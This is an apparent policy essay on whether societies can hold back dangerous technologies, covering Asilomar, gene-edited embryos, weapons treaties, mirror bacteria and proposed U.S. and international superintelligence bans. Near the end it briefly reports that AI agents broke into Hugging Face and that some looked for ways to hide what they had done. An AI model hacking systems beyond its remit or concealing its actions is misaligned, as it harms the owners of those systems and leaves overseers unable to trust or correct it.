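The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. These included sealed cabinets, filtered air and strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the U.S. National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments, including cloning the gene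 for botulinum toxin.

The scientists gave up very little. The strictest part of the pause lasted seven months, and commercial products were years away. They also had selfish reasons to be careful, since laboratory workers would have been the first to fall ill and many scientists feared that politicians would otherwise write the rules, so this is an impure case by AI Impacts' standard. Nor did everyone follow the guidelines once valuable results were within reach. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the results and started again.

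The danger turned out to be much smaller than Berg had feared, and officials began to relax the guidelines within three years. By 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by bacteria. The episode is good evidence that scientists can stop together for long enough to design safeguards, but it doesn't show that they would give up a valuable technology for good, because nobody asked them to. Scientists have since called for a more lasting refusal to build mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules.

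### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. The editing tool CRISPR, introduced in 2012, brought this within reach of almost any fertility clinic with a competent molecular biologist. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to go ahead until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

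Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly allowed it.

Despite broad scientific opposition, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used edited human embryos to start pregnancies. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on, so the girls stood to gain little. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and nobody knows whether they protect the girls. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019.

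Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui for creating the first gene-edited babies. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China had relied on a guideline without criminal penalties, but in 2021 it made implanting edited embryos a crime. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead.

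By early 2026 no further births from edited embryos had come to light. China and Britain still banned the practice, and in the United States a budget clause that Congress must keep renewing barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application. But in 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced they would work on editing embryos, and Preventive said it had raised $30 million. That year, three gene and cell therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium.

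People have given up little so far by not editing embryos, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would be far more tempting if scientists learned to use it to make children smarter or longer-lived.

Defenders and critics of the inevitability thesis can both use this case. If a thousand laboratories (an invented number) were able to edit a baby and one did, 99.9 per cent obeyed the norm. Their compliance kept the number of edited children to three, which is a success because each additional child adds to the harm. The same level of compliance would be a complete failure with a technology that could end civilization the first time anybody used it.

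### Counting what people did not build

We can't tell from either collection how often people resist temptation. Maas argues that the usual impression is too pessimistic, because historians write about weapons that appeared and treaties that failed, while rejected proposals end up in footnotes or locked archives. People who hear of one tend to assume it would never have worked. Suppose people could have built 100 tempting technologies, but built 60 and refused 40. If the records include all 60 but only 10 of the refusals, people will seem to have refused 14 per cent of the technologies (10 out of 70) instead of 40 per cent.

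The opposite error is to count a technology as an example of restraint when it simply wasn't worth building. Nuclear-powered aircraft were heavy, expensive and less useful once long-range missiles existed. Teller's enormous bomb would have had few targets that smaller ones could not destroy. If three-quarters of Maas's 160 candidates would have been abandoned anyway, 40 would remain. We still couldn't calculate how often people show restraint, because nobody has made a matching list of the dangerous and tempting technologies that people did build.

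If people had no interest in a technology, removing a taboo against it should change nothing. Geoengineering papers increased more than twentyfold within three years of Crutzen's essay, so the taboo had been holding researchers back. Gene splicing also expanded quickly after Asilomar. This test can't identify a refusal that has lasted, because it works only after restraint has ended.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer cruder evidence in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book. They point out that governments slow down many useful things, including new medicines, housing and nuclear power, often more than the two of them think wise. This shows that law has some power over profitable technology. But in most of their examples, one country made an industry slower or more expensive, and people still built the products.

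### Does a delay refute the thesis?

None of these cases refutes the thesis if it means only that any feasible technology will eventually be built, because somebody may still cool the planet in 2040 or edit a thousand embryos in 2050. But even this version may be false. Clancy gives reasons to think that inventors explore the possibilities haphazardly and that technologies with an early lead tend to keep it, so some feasible technologies may never appear. He also gives reasons to expect the opposite, since inventors can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes.

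Restraint has sometimes delayed tempting technologies long enough to do some good. Gene splicers stopped for seven months and used the time to design safeguards. Geoengineering has gone unbuilt for half a century. People also don't always think they ought to do whatever they can do. Berg and most embryologists could have gone ahead but chose not to.

The four cases support only the narrower claim that people have held back when nobody who could have acted stood to make a large, immediate private gain. The benefits of a cooler planet would go to everyone, vaccine companies could not charge much more for arriving early, the gene splicers only had to wait, and embryo testing already did most of what parents wanted. The cases therefore leave open whether norms or national laws would restrain someone who expected to become enormously rich or powerful. The recent start-ups in geoengineering and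 embryo editing suggest that restraint weakens once investors think they can make money.

Both collections aim to inform the debate about AI, and both are cautious about applying their cases to it. Maas observes that people have found it easier to give up technologies that needed many years of work before they earned anything, that a single institution controlled, or that the public disliked. AI has these features weakly or not at all. Korzekwa adds that a taboo works best on a young field, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. He also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. He points out that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with how much people built, so a norm that prevented most of the building prevented most of the harm. If a single AI system could endanger the world, a norm as strong as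 the one against nuclear power would not be enough.

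## Have treaty bans on weapons held?

Vaccine companies, gene splicers and embryologists gave up fairly little when they held back. Restraint is harder with weapons, because a government that gives one up may lose a war to a government that kept it. Several treaties nonetheless require their members to do without a particular weapon.

Whether such a ban has held depends on the standard. The strictest is that nobody has broken it, which speed limits would also fail. A looser one is that fewer countries have the weapon than would have had it without the treaty, though we can only guess at that second number. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe may care only that it hasn't happened.

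### Germs without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports 189 member countries.

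The ban depends on purpose and quantity, because germs that can be used as weapons also have peaceful uses. A member country may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but only in amounts that a peaceful purpose could justify.

Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the Biological Weapons Convention has no independent inspection body. Members have agreed to report on their laboratories every year, but nobody checks the reports. A country that suspects another can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request, even when it is the one suspected.

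The Soviet Union, one of those five, was soon breaking the convention on a large scale. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax a year in wartime.

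In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments suspected a leak but could not inspect the site. They learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

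Alibek later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the U.S. offensive programme in 1969. If they sincerely believed this, inspections of American laboratories might have weakened their reason for continuing, though the belief may also have been convenient for them.

In its annual compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) concludes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet biological weapons programme and still has an offensive one. It cites costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons, and Russia's annual declarations of "nothing new to declare." The department also finds North Korea in violation and says that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological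 Weapons Status at a Glance*, China denies ever having had an active programme, but American reports allege that it did.

These judgments come from a rival government and rest partly on secret evidence, and American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003. Russia also makes accusations, and in November 2022 the Security Council rejected its request to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The lack of inspectors makes cheating easier and also makes it hard for an innocent country to clear its name.

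Governments spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection protocol to fix this, but the United States rejected it in 2001 because it thought inspectors would miss violations and expose commercial and military secrets. In 2022 governments set up a working group to try again. Its December 2025 session ended without an agreed report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

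By late August 2026, officials calculated that 93.5 per cent of the draft was marked green, meaning agreed, or yellow. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the group had only five working days left, in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding." NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says delegates were still arguing over trade. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while others want to remain free to refuse sales that might help someone make a weapon.

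Even a successful December session would not create inspectors, and much of the draft's wording on verification concerns what later discussions might cover. Russia and the United States both say they favour checks. In March 2026, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism," according to TASS's *Several countries working to enhance existing pathogens*. The same month, DiNanno told U.S. senators that he would seek "verifiable and enforceable" agreements (*Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, 2026). Governments risk little by making such statements while no inspection protocol is close to completion.

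Part of the difficulty is technical. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that earlier negotiators considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can also grow germs. Judging a site from a distance is risky. In 1998, he notes, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making forbidden weapons.

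### Chemical weapons and their inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 members to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

This treaty does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They visit factories that handle relevant chemicals, and they watched members destroy their weapons. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes in total, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. No other treaty has led to the verified destruction of so much of a weapon that armies already had.

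But inspectors can count only what they know about. Albania joined the convention in 1994 but did not acknowledge its 16 tonnes of mustard agent until 2003, according to the Arms Control Association. It finished destroying them in 2007. The convention allows any member to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but no government is known to have used this power. A government that demands one and finds nothing will look foolish and may receive a similar demand in return.

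Syria's concealment was far more serious. In August 2013 its forces attacked Ghouta, a district outside Damascus, with the nerve agent sarin, and killed hundreds of people. Syria was not yet a member, but under threat of American air strikes it joined within weeks. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. Investigators later found that Syrian forces had dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine on Douma in 2018. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government promised to cooperate, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might need inspection.

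Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of chemical weapons by 2017. In 2018, a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents designed in the Soviet Union, poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Another nearly killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Western governments blamed Russia, which denied both attacks. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports American findings that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to meet their obligations.

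Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024, and a European finding on his death followed in early 2026. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, then urged the OPCW to inspect suspect sites in Russia. She wants members to suspend Russia's voting rights if it refuses. Lavrov describes the OPCW as a tool of a few Western states. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked the UN secretary-general to review the separate procedure for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks. The procedure dates from 1990, so a review could be sensible, but several of these governments would also have reason to want a weaker procedure.

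*Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reports that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993. Gas killed roughly 90,000 in the First World War. The wars differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the convention, but no army has used gas on that scale since the convention took effect, and most of the countries that owned large stocks no longer have them. The convention fails the strict standard but does well on the other two.

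### A laser weapon that armies gave up early

In October 1995 governments agreed to add a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The protocol forbids members to use laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, or to transfer them to anyone. It does not forbid developing or owning them, and it provides for no inspections. It also does not cover the lasers soldiers use to measure distances, though these can injure eyes by accident.

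The ban on blinding lasers came after the prototypes but before armies had the weapon in large numbers, although people often describe it as a ban on a weapon that did not exist. In 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable blinding laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs, and the U.S. Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes at long range. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's laser the month the protocol was adopted, and China reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 around 2000 after producing a couple of dozen.

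Nobody has shown that any army has used a blinding laser weapon in war since the ban. Pilots and sailors have reported eye injuries from lasers, but doctors examining a damaged retina cannot easily tell whether the cause was a forbidden weapon, a range-finder or a "dazzler," a permitted device that blinds people temporarily. Because there are no inspectors, countries may hold small secret stocks, but any such stocks have had no visible effect on how countries fight.

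### Nuclear weapons

Governments considered a ban on nuclear weapons soon after the first ones exploded. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946, would have given an international body control of the raw materials for bombs and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its own bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe call the early post-war years a rare moment when the great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race.

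The talks stalled because the Americans would surrender their bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy, politics within the United States and worries about sovereignty. Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949, so he may never have intended to accept any version of the plan.

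The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, and forbids its other members to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit reactors and fuel plants to check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium. Hatz reports Boudreaux's view that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading further.

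Several members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have cheated. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and outsiders discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Libya bought bomb designs and equipment, then gave them up in 2003. North Korea broke the rules, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons.

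The number of countries with nuclear weapons has stayed low. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union.

It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. South Korea and Taiwan both worked on a bomb and stopped largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted. Other countries concluded that a bomb would cost too much or frighten their neighbours into building one. But the treaty made it easier to stay out of a race, because a country that abstained could see inspectors checking its neighbours. Without those inspections, the United States would probably have had to put more pressure on more countries.

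The stricter Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. More than 70 countries have joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make the weapons shameful, as earlier agreements did for poison gas, a change that took decades.

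The world had about 12,200 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to a Stockholm peace research institute's figures, reported in Mail.ru's *SIPRI*. That is about a sixth of the 1986 peak, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to cuts. New START, the last agreement limiting their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. China, with about 620 warheads, is adding to its arsenal faster than any other country. Russia revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*.

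### The four cases compared

| Weapon | Military usefulness | Ease of verification | Dual use | Did the ban come first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Doubtful in battle, potentially vast against populations | Hard: small laboratories and ordinary equipment are enough | Very high | No, several countries had programmes | A huge secret Soviet violation, very little known use |
| Chemical | Low against troops with masks, high against people without them | Moderate: inspectors can count declared stocks but may miss hidden ones | High | No, it came about 80 years after large-scale use | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria went on using gas |
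| Blinding lasers | Modest | Hard, and nobody tries | High for lasers, low for weapons built to blind | It came after prototypes but before wide deployment | No confirmed use in war |
| Nuclear | Very high, mainly as a deterrent | Fairly good for fuel plants, poorer for hidden sites | High | No, but it came before most countries could build one | Nine possessors, no use in war since 1945 |

Judging by the table, verification alone probably doesn't determine whether a ban holds. The protocol on blinding lasers has the best record despite having no inspectors, and inspectors did not stop Syria or North Korea. But both countries badly wanted their weapons, and few armies wanted blinding lasers as much.

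### Do states ban only what they don't want?

The main objection to using weapons treaties as evidence is that governments give up weapons they have no use for and keep the ones that matter. If so, the treaties don't show whether law could stop a technology that offers great wealth or power.

Plenty of evidence supports the objection. Erath, who supports the chemical weapons ban, accepts the general view that the weapons have "little military utility." Lewis says biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. By contrast, all nine nuclear powers have kept the weapons they think guarantee their survival. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines once they feared a Russian invasion and wanted mines again.

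Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have also discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia, which, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop these weapons. Members decide by consensus, so one unwilling country can block a ban. Under the same rule they banned blinding lasers, which the major powers could do without.

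Biological weapons have been used more often than Lewis claims when he writes that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. Some people have also found uses for weapons that most generals dislike. Assad, for instance, found gas effective against towns whose inhabitants had no masks.

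The objection also overlooks that a general may want a weapon only because the enemy might have it. A treaty that both sides trust then lets them both do without it. If he thinks the weapon worthless whatever the enemy has, a treaty changes nothing. Critics therefore can't conclude, just because two governments gave up a weapon, that neither had ever wanted it.

Blinding lasers fit both accounts. They would not have decided many battles, since a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot him, and armies kept the range-finders and dazzlers they valued more. But the Chinese and American militaries had already paid to develop blinding weapons, and they are unlikely to have done so for something useless. The United States also opposed a ban until shortly before the protocol was signed. The most likely explanation is that the weapon had modest appeal and that the campaign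 against it succeeded before budgets, careers and training depended on the weapon. This supports early bans, but it is weak evidence about technologies with enormous appeal.

The Soviet government plainly wanted biological weapons but signed the ban anyway, which contradicts the usual objection that states sign bans only on weapons they don't want. However, the Soviet programme supports a more damaging claim, that states *obey* only the bans on weapons they don't want. Defenders of treaties can reply that the convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet case shows what happens when a government wants a weapon and nobody is checking. The case cannot show whether good inspections would have stopped the programme or merely led the government to hide it better.

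The ban on chemical weapons comes closer to testing whether states will give up weapons they value. The United States and Russia had made tens of thousands of tonnes, and they destroyed their declared stocks under inspection. But by then the Cold War was over and both had better weapons, so they gave up less than it seems.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best counterexample to the objection. South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden all had serious reasons to want a bomb and could probably have built one. They went without for decades, as have most other countries with the necessary industry. Many received something in return, such as a promise of American protection, and the treaty did not require the five recognized nuclear powers to give up anything immediately. So governments will forgo a very useful weapon, but usually when they get enough in return, and nobody has yet found an offer that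 would persuade the leading powers to be the first to give one up.

Another worry is that treaties restrain only honest governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) records the view that arms control does little to restrain America's adversaries and restrains American forces too much, as well as the opposite view that it limits forces and guards against surprise. The worry proved correct for biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was developing for about two decades after Nixon renounced them for the United States. The Soviet Union gained almost nothing from them, partly because American nuclear weapons deterred any attack. A country that obeyed a ban on something more decisive than nuclear weapons would have no such protection against one that cheated.

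If a technology would kill its own builders, the objection becomes a reason to expect a ban to work, provided that governments believe in the danger. Lewis considers a shared perception of the risk the first condition for any agreement on AI. He thinks that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 created that perception for nuclear weapons, and that China and Russia do not now seem willing to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. Leaders who expect the technology to make them rich or dominant will hold on to it, as states have held on to nuclear weapons, rather than ban it as they banned blinding lasers.

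### Between breaking a ban and causing a catastrophe

The Biological Weapons Convention failed badly by the strict standard, yet no biological war followed. Making a weapon and using it are separate decisions. Soviet scientists could fill tanks with anthrax for years, and people outside the programme were safe as long as nobody ordered an attack and nothing leaked. Anthrax did leak at Sverdlovsk, where fewer than a hundred people died, partly because it does not normally spread from person to person. Smallpox does, and the same programme was working on that too.

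The Non-Proliferation Treaty can work despite a few violations because a tenth nuclear power would not automatically start a nuclear war. Fear of retaliation would restrain it, as it has restrained the other nine. Inspectors and diplomats therefore have time to respond to a violation, which has often taken them years.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and outsiders learned what it had been building only 17 years later, from the defector Vladimir Pasechnik. A ban on superintelligence or self-spreading organisms would fail if a violation took that long to discover. There may be no time to discover a violation before the catastrophe if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, or if an organism escapes during its first test.

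## Can a law define the forbidden thing before it exists?

If the first violation of a ban could cause the catastrophe, legislators have to define the forbidden technology before anyone has built it. The definition must be precise enough for a court to recognize the technology and for an honest researcher to avoid making it.

### Too early to know, too late to stop

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change the course of a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it. He recalled that a British royal commission in the early years of motoring thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A commission with that view could hardly have drafted a sensible law on exhaust fumes.

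This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct later and keeping alternatives available. That works for a petrol additive, but nobody can reverse an extinction. A ban meant to prevent extinction has to come early, when people know least about the technology.

But how little people know beforehand depends on the technology. The dilemma is worst when they can learn about its harms only by using it. Sometimes they can work out a good deal about those harms in advance from what it would be made of.

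### A cell that chemists can define

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Its molecules would fit one another well but would fit those of ordinary life poorly.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making one. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells herself. The group thought success was probably at least ten years away and would take a large investment.

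The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells also cut bacterial proteins into fragments that alert the rest of the body, but the enzymes that do the cutting work poorly on mirror proteins. An infection might therefore spread without provoking much of a defence. Mirror bacteria would also have few natural enemies, because the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them and microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting them.

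Mirror bacteria could not live on most ordinary food, because its sugars and amino acids have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and the common gut bacterium *E. coli* can grow on glycerol. A mirror photosynthetic bacterium would need little more than light, carbon dioxide and minerals.

The scientists proposed restricting mirror organisms but not mirror molecules. Chemists could go on making mirror proteins and mirror DNA, which cannot reproduce by themselves. Some mirror molecules are useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Etelcalcetide, for example, a drug for dialysis patients, consists mostly of right-handed amino acids. But nobody could make a mirror bacterium, even one with built-in safeguards to stop it from surviving outside the laboratory, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

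A mirror cell is unusually easy to define in law. Chemists can measure the handedness of a sample with standard instruments, and biologists can see whether a cell divides. Researchers know before they start whether a project is meant to produce a mirror cell. The danger also follows from the property that defines the organism, and Sandberg thinks dangers are easiest to predict in such cases. The law would need a rule for cells with both natural and mirror parts, but lawyers solve such problems routinely.

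It is harder to decide at what point before a complete mirror cell a ban should begin. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines that in bacteria contain more than 50 proteins and long strands of RNA. A mirror ribosome would let companies make mirror medicines more cheaply. It would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build, so anyone who had built one would be much closer to the forbidden organism. Scientists met to discuss the risks in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September, but they have not settled which intermediate steps to restrict.

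Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou has built some of the largest mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and should not be a reason to stop research on mirror molecules. He objects to a ban that begins too early, so his argument is compatible with a ban on mirror cells themselves.

A more basic objection is that nobody has ever observed a mirror infection. Mirror bacteria might starve in the wild, or immune systems might detect them better than the scientists fear. But researchers can test some of this with mirror proteins and sugars, which can't reproduce, so they can partly avoid Collingridge's dilemma. A mistaken ban would also do little harm, because the main proposed use for mirror cells is to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways, though at greater expense.

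Existing law covers part of the danger. The Biological Weapons Convention applies to germs "whatever their origin or method of production," so it already prohibits mirror bacteria as weapons. Its drafters had probably never imagined such an organism, but their ban includes it because they defined the offence by its purpose. That definition doesn't apply to a scientist who makes a mirror cell out of curiosity and lets it escape. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating such cells, which would cover that scientist, but the recommendation is not binding.

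### Superintelligence and the problem of ability

Superintelligence has no distinctive ingredient. It might run on the same chips and much the same code as a permitted system, and its builders would probably intend it for peaceful purposes. People who want to forbid it therefore define it by what it could do.

Britain has tried to outlaw drugs before they exist. Chemists kept inventing new ones faster than Parliament could ban them, so the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 made it an offence to supply anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect." That includes drugs nobody has invented yet, but it would also have included coffee, so the Act had to exempt caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, medicines and food. A law that defines what it forbids by effect covers future inventions, but lawmakers then have to identify and exempt the many familiar things that have the same effect.

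In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). Their description of the AI it would ban changed within three weeks. Their one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks." By 23 September the AI had to exceed human performance across "most domains," according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that equalled people at writing, coding and translation might have met only the earlier description.

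In both versions, an AI also counts as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the U.S. government.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks." They admit that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but consider this one a special case.

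| | U.S. bill | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks |
| What else is forbidden | Any system with one of six "precursor" traits | Training above a set amount of computing, and research that advances towards superintelligence |
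| How long it lasts | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for other advanced AI | Until people can build superintelligence safely, perhaps decades |
| Where it applies | The United States, which must also seek international agreements | Worldwide, under American and Chinese leadership |

Every phrase in the American definition leaves something for a court to decide. An AI might exceed the average person but not the best specialist, and the law would have to specify which comparison counts. Whether an AI exceeds people in "most domains" depends on how a regulator divides them. A system might be better than people at mathematics and programming but worse at judging character. It may pass the halfway mark on a list of 100 domains if the list divides mathematics into 30 branches, but fall well short if the list treats mathematics as a single domain.

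The clause on disempowering humanity describes the danger more directly, but nobody can safely test for it, because an inspector can't let a system try to overthrow a government to see whether it could. Evidence would have to come from smaller tests, and people would disagree about what the results implied.

The draft agreement's definition has the opposite fault of being too narrow. An AI that surpassed people at 99 out of 100 cognitive tasks could be extremely dangerous but would fall outside it. This matters little because the prohibitions don't depend on the definition. They apply to amounts of computing and kinds of research, so inspectors would never have to decide whether a finished system was superintelligent.

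### Does the American bill ban today's AI?

The American bill again uses abilities, this time to stop developers before they reach superintelligence. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, even if the system stayed inside the company. The six characteristics it lists include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the libertarian magazine Reason.

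An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, was much narrower. It treats an AI as superintelligent only if the AI has, or could easily acquire, every characteristic on the bill's list.

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November 2026 that the Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw AI that people already use. He relied partly on the sponsors' press release, which says that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI."

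He is clearly right about hacking, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before the bill appeared. He is nearly as clearly right about deception, since some of those agents looked for ways to hide what they had done. The word "deceive" is also so broad that it might cover a poker program that bluffs.

It is less clear whether the leading systems have the trait about AI research. Schlangen cites METR's estimate, from November 2026, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether a doubling is "greatly" faster is debatable. He thinks the word "automate" settles it, but a court could decide that a system automates the process of research only if it does the whole job, including choosing what to study.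 His objection to the bill stands despite this doubt, because one trait is enough and the leading systems have at least one.

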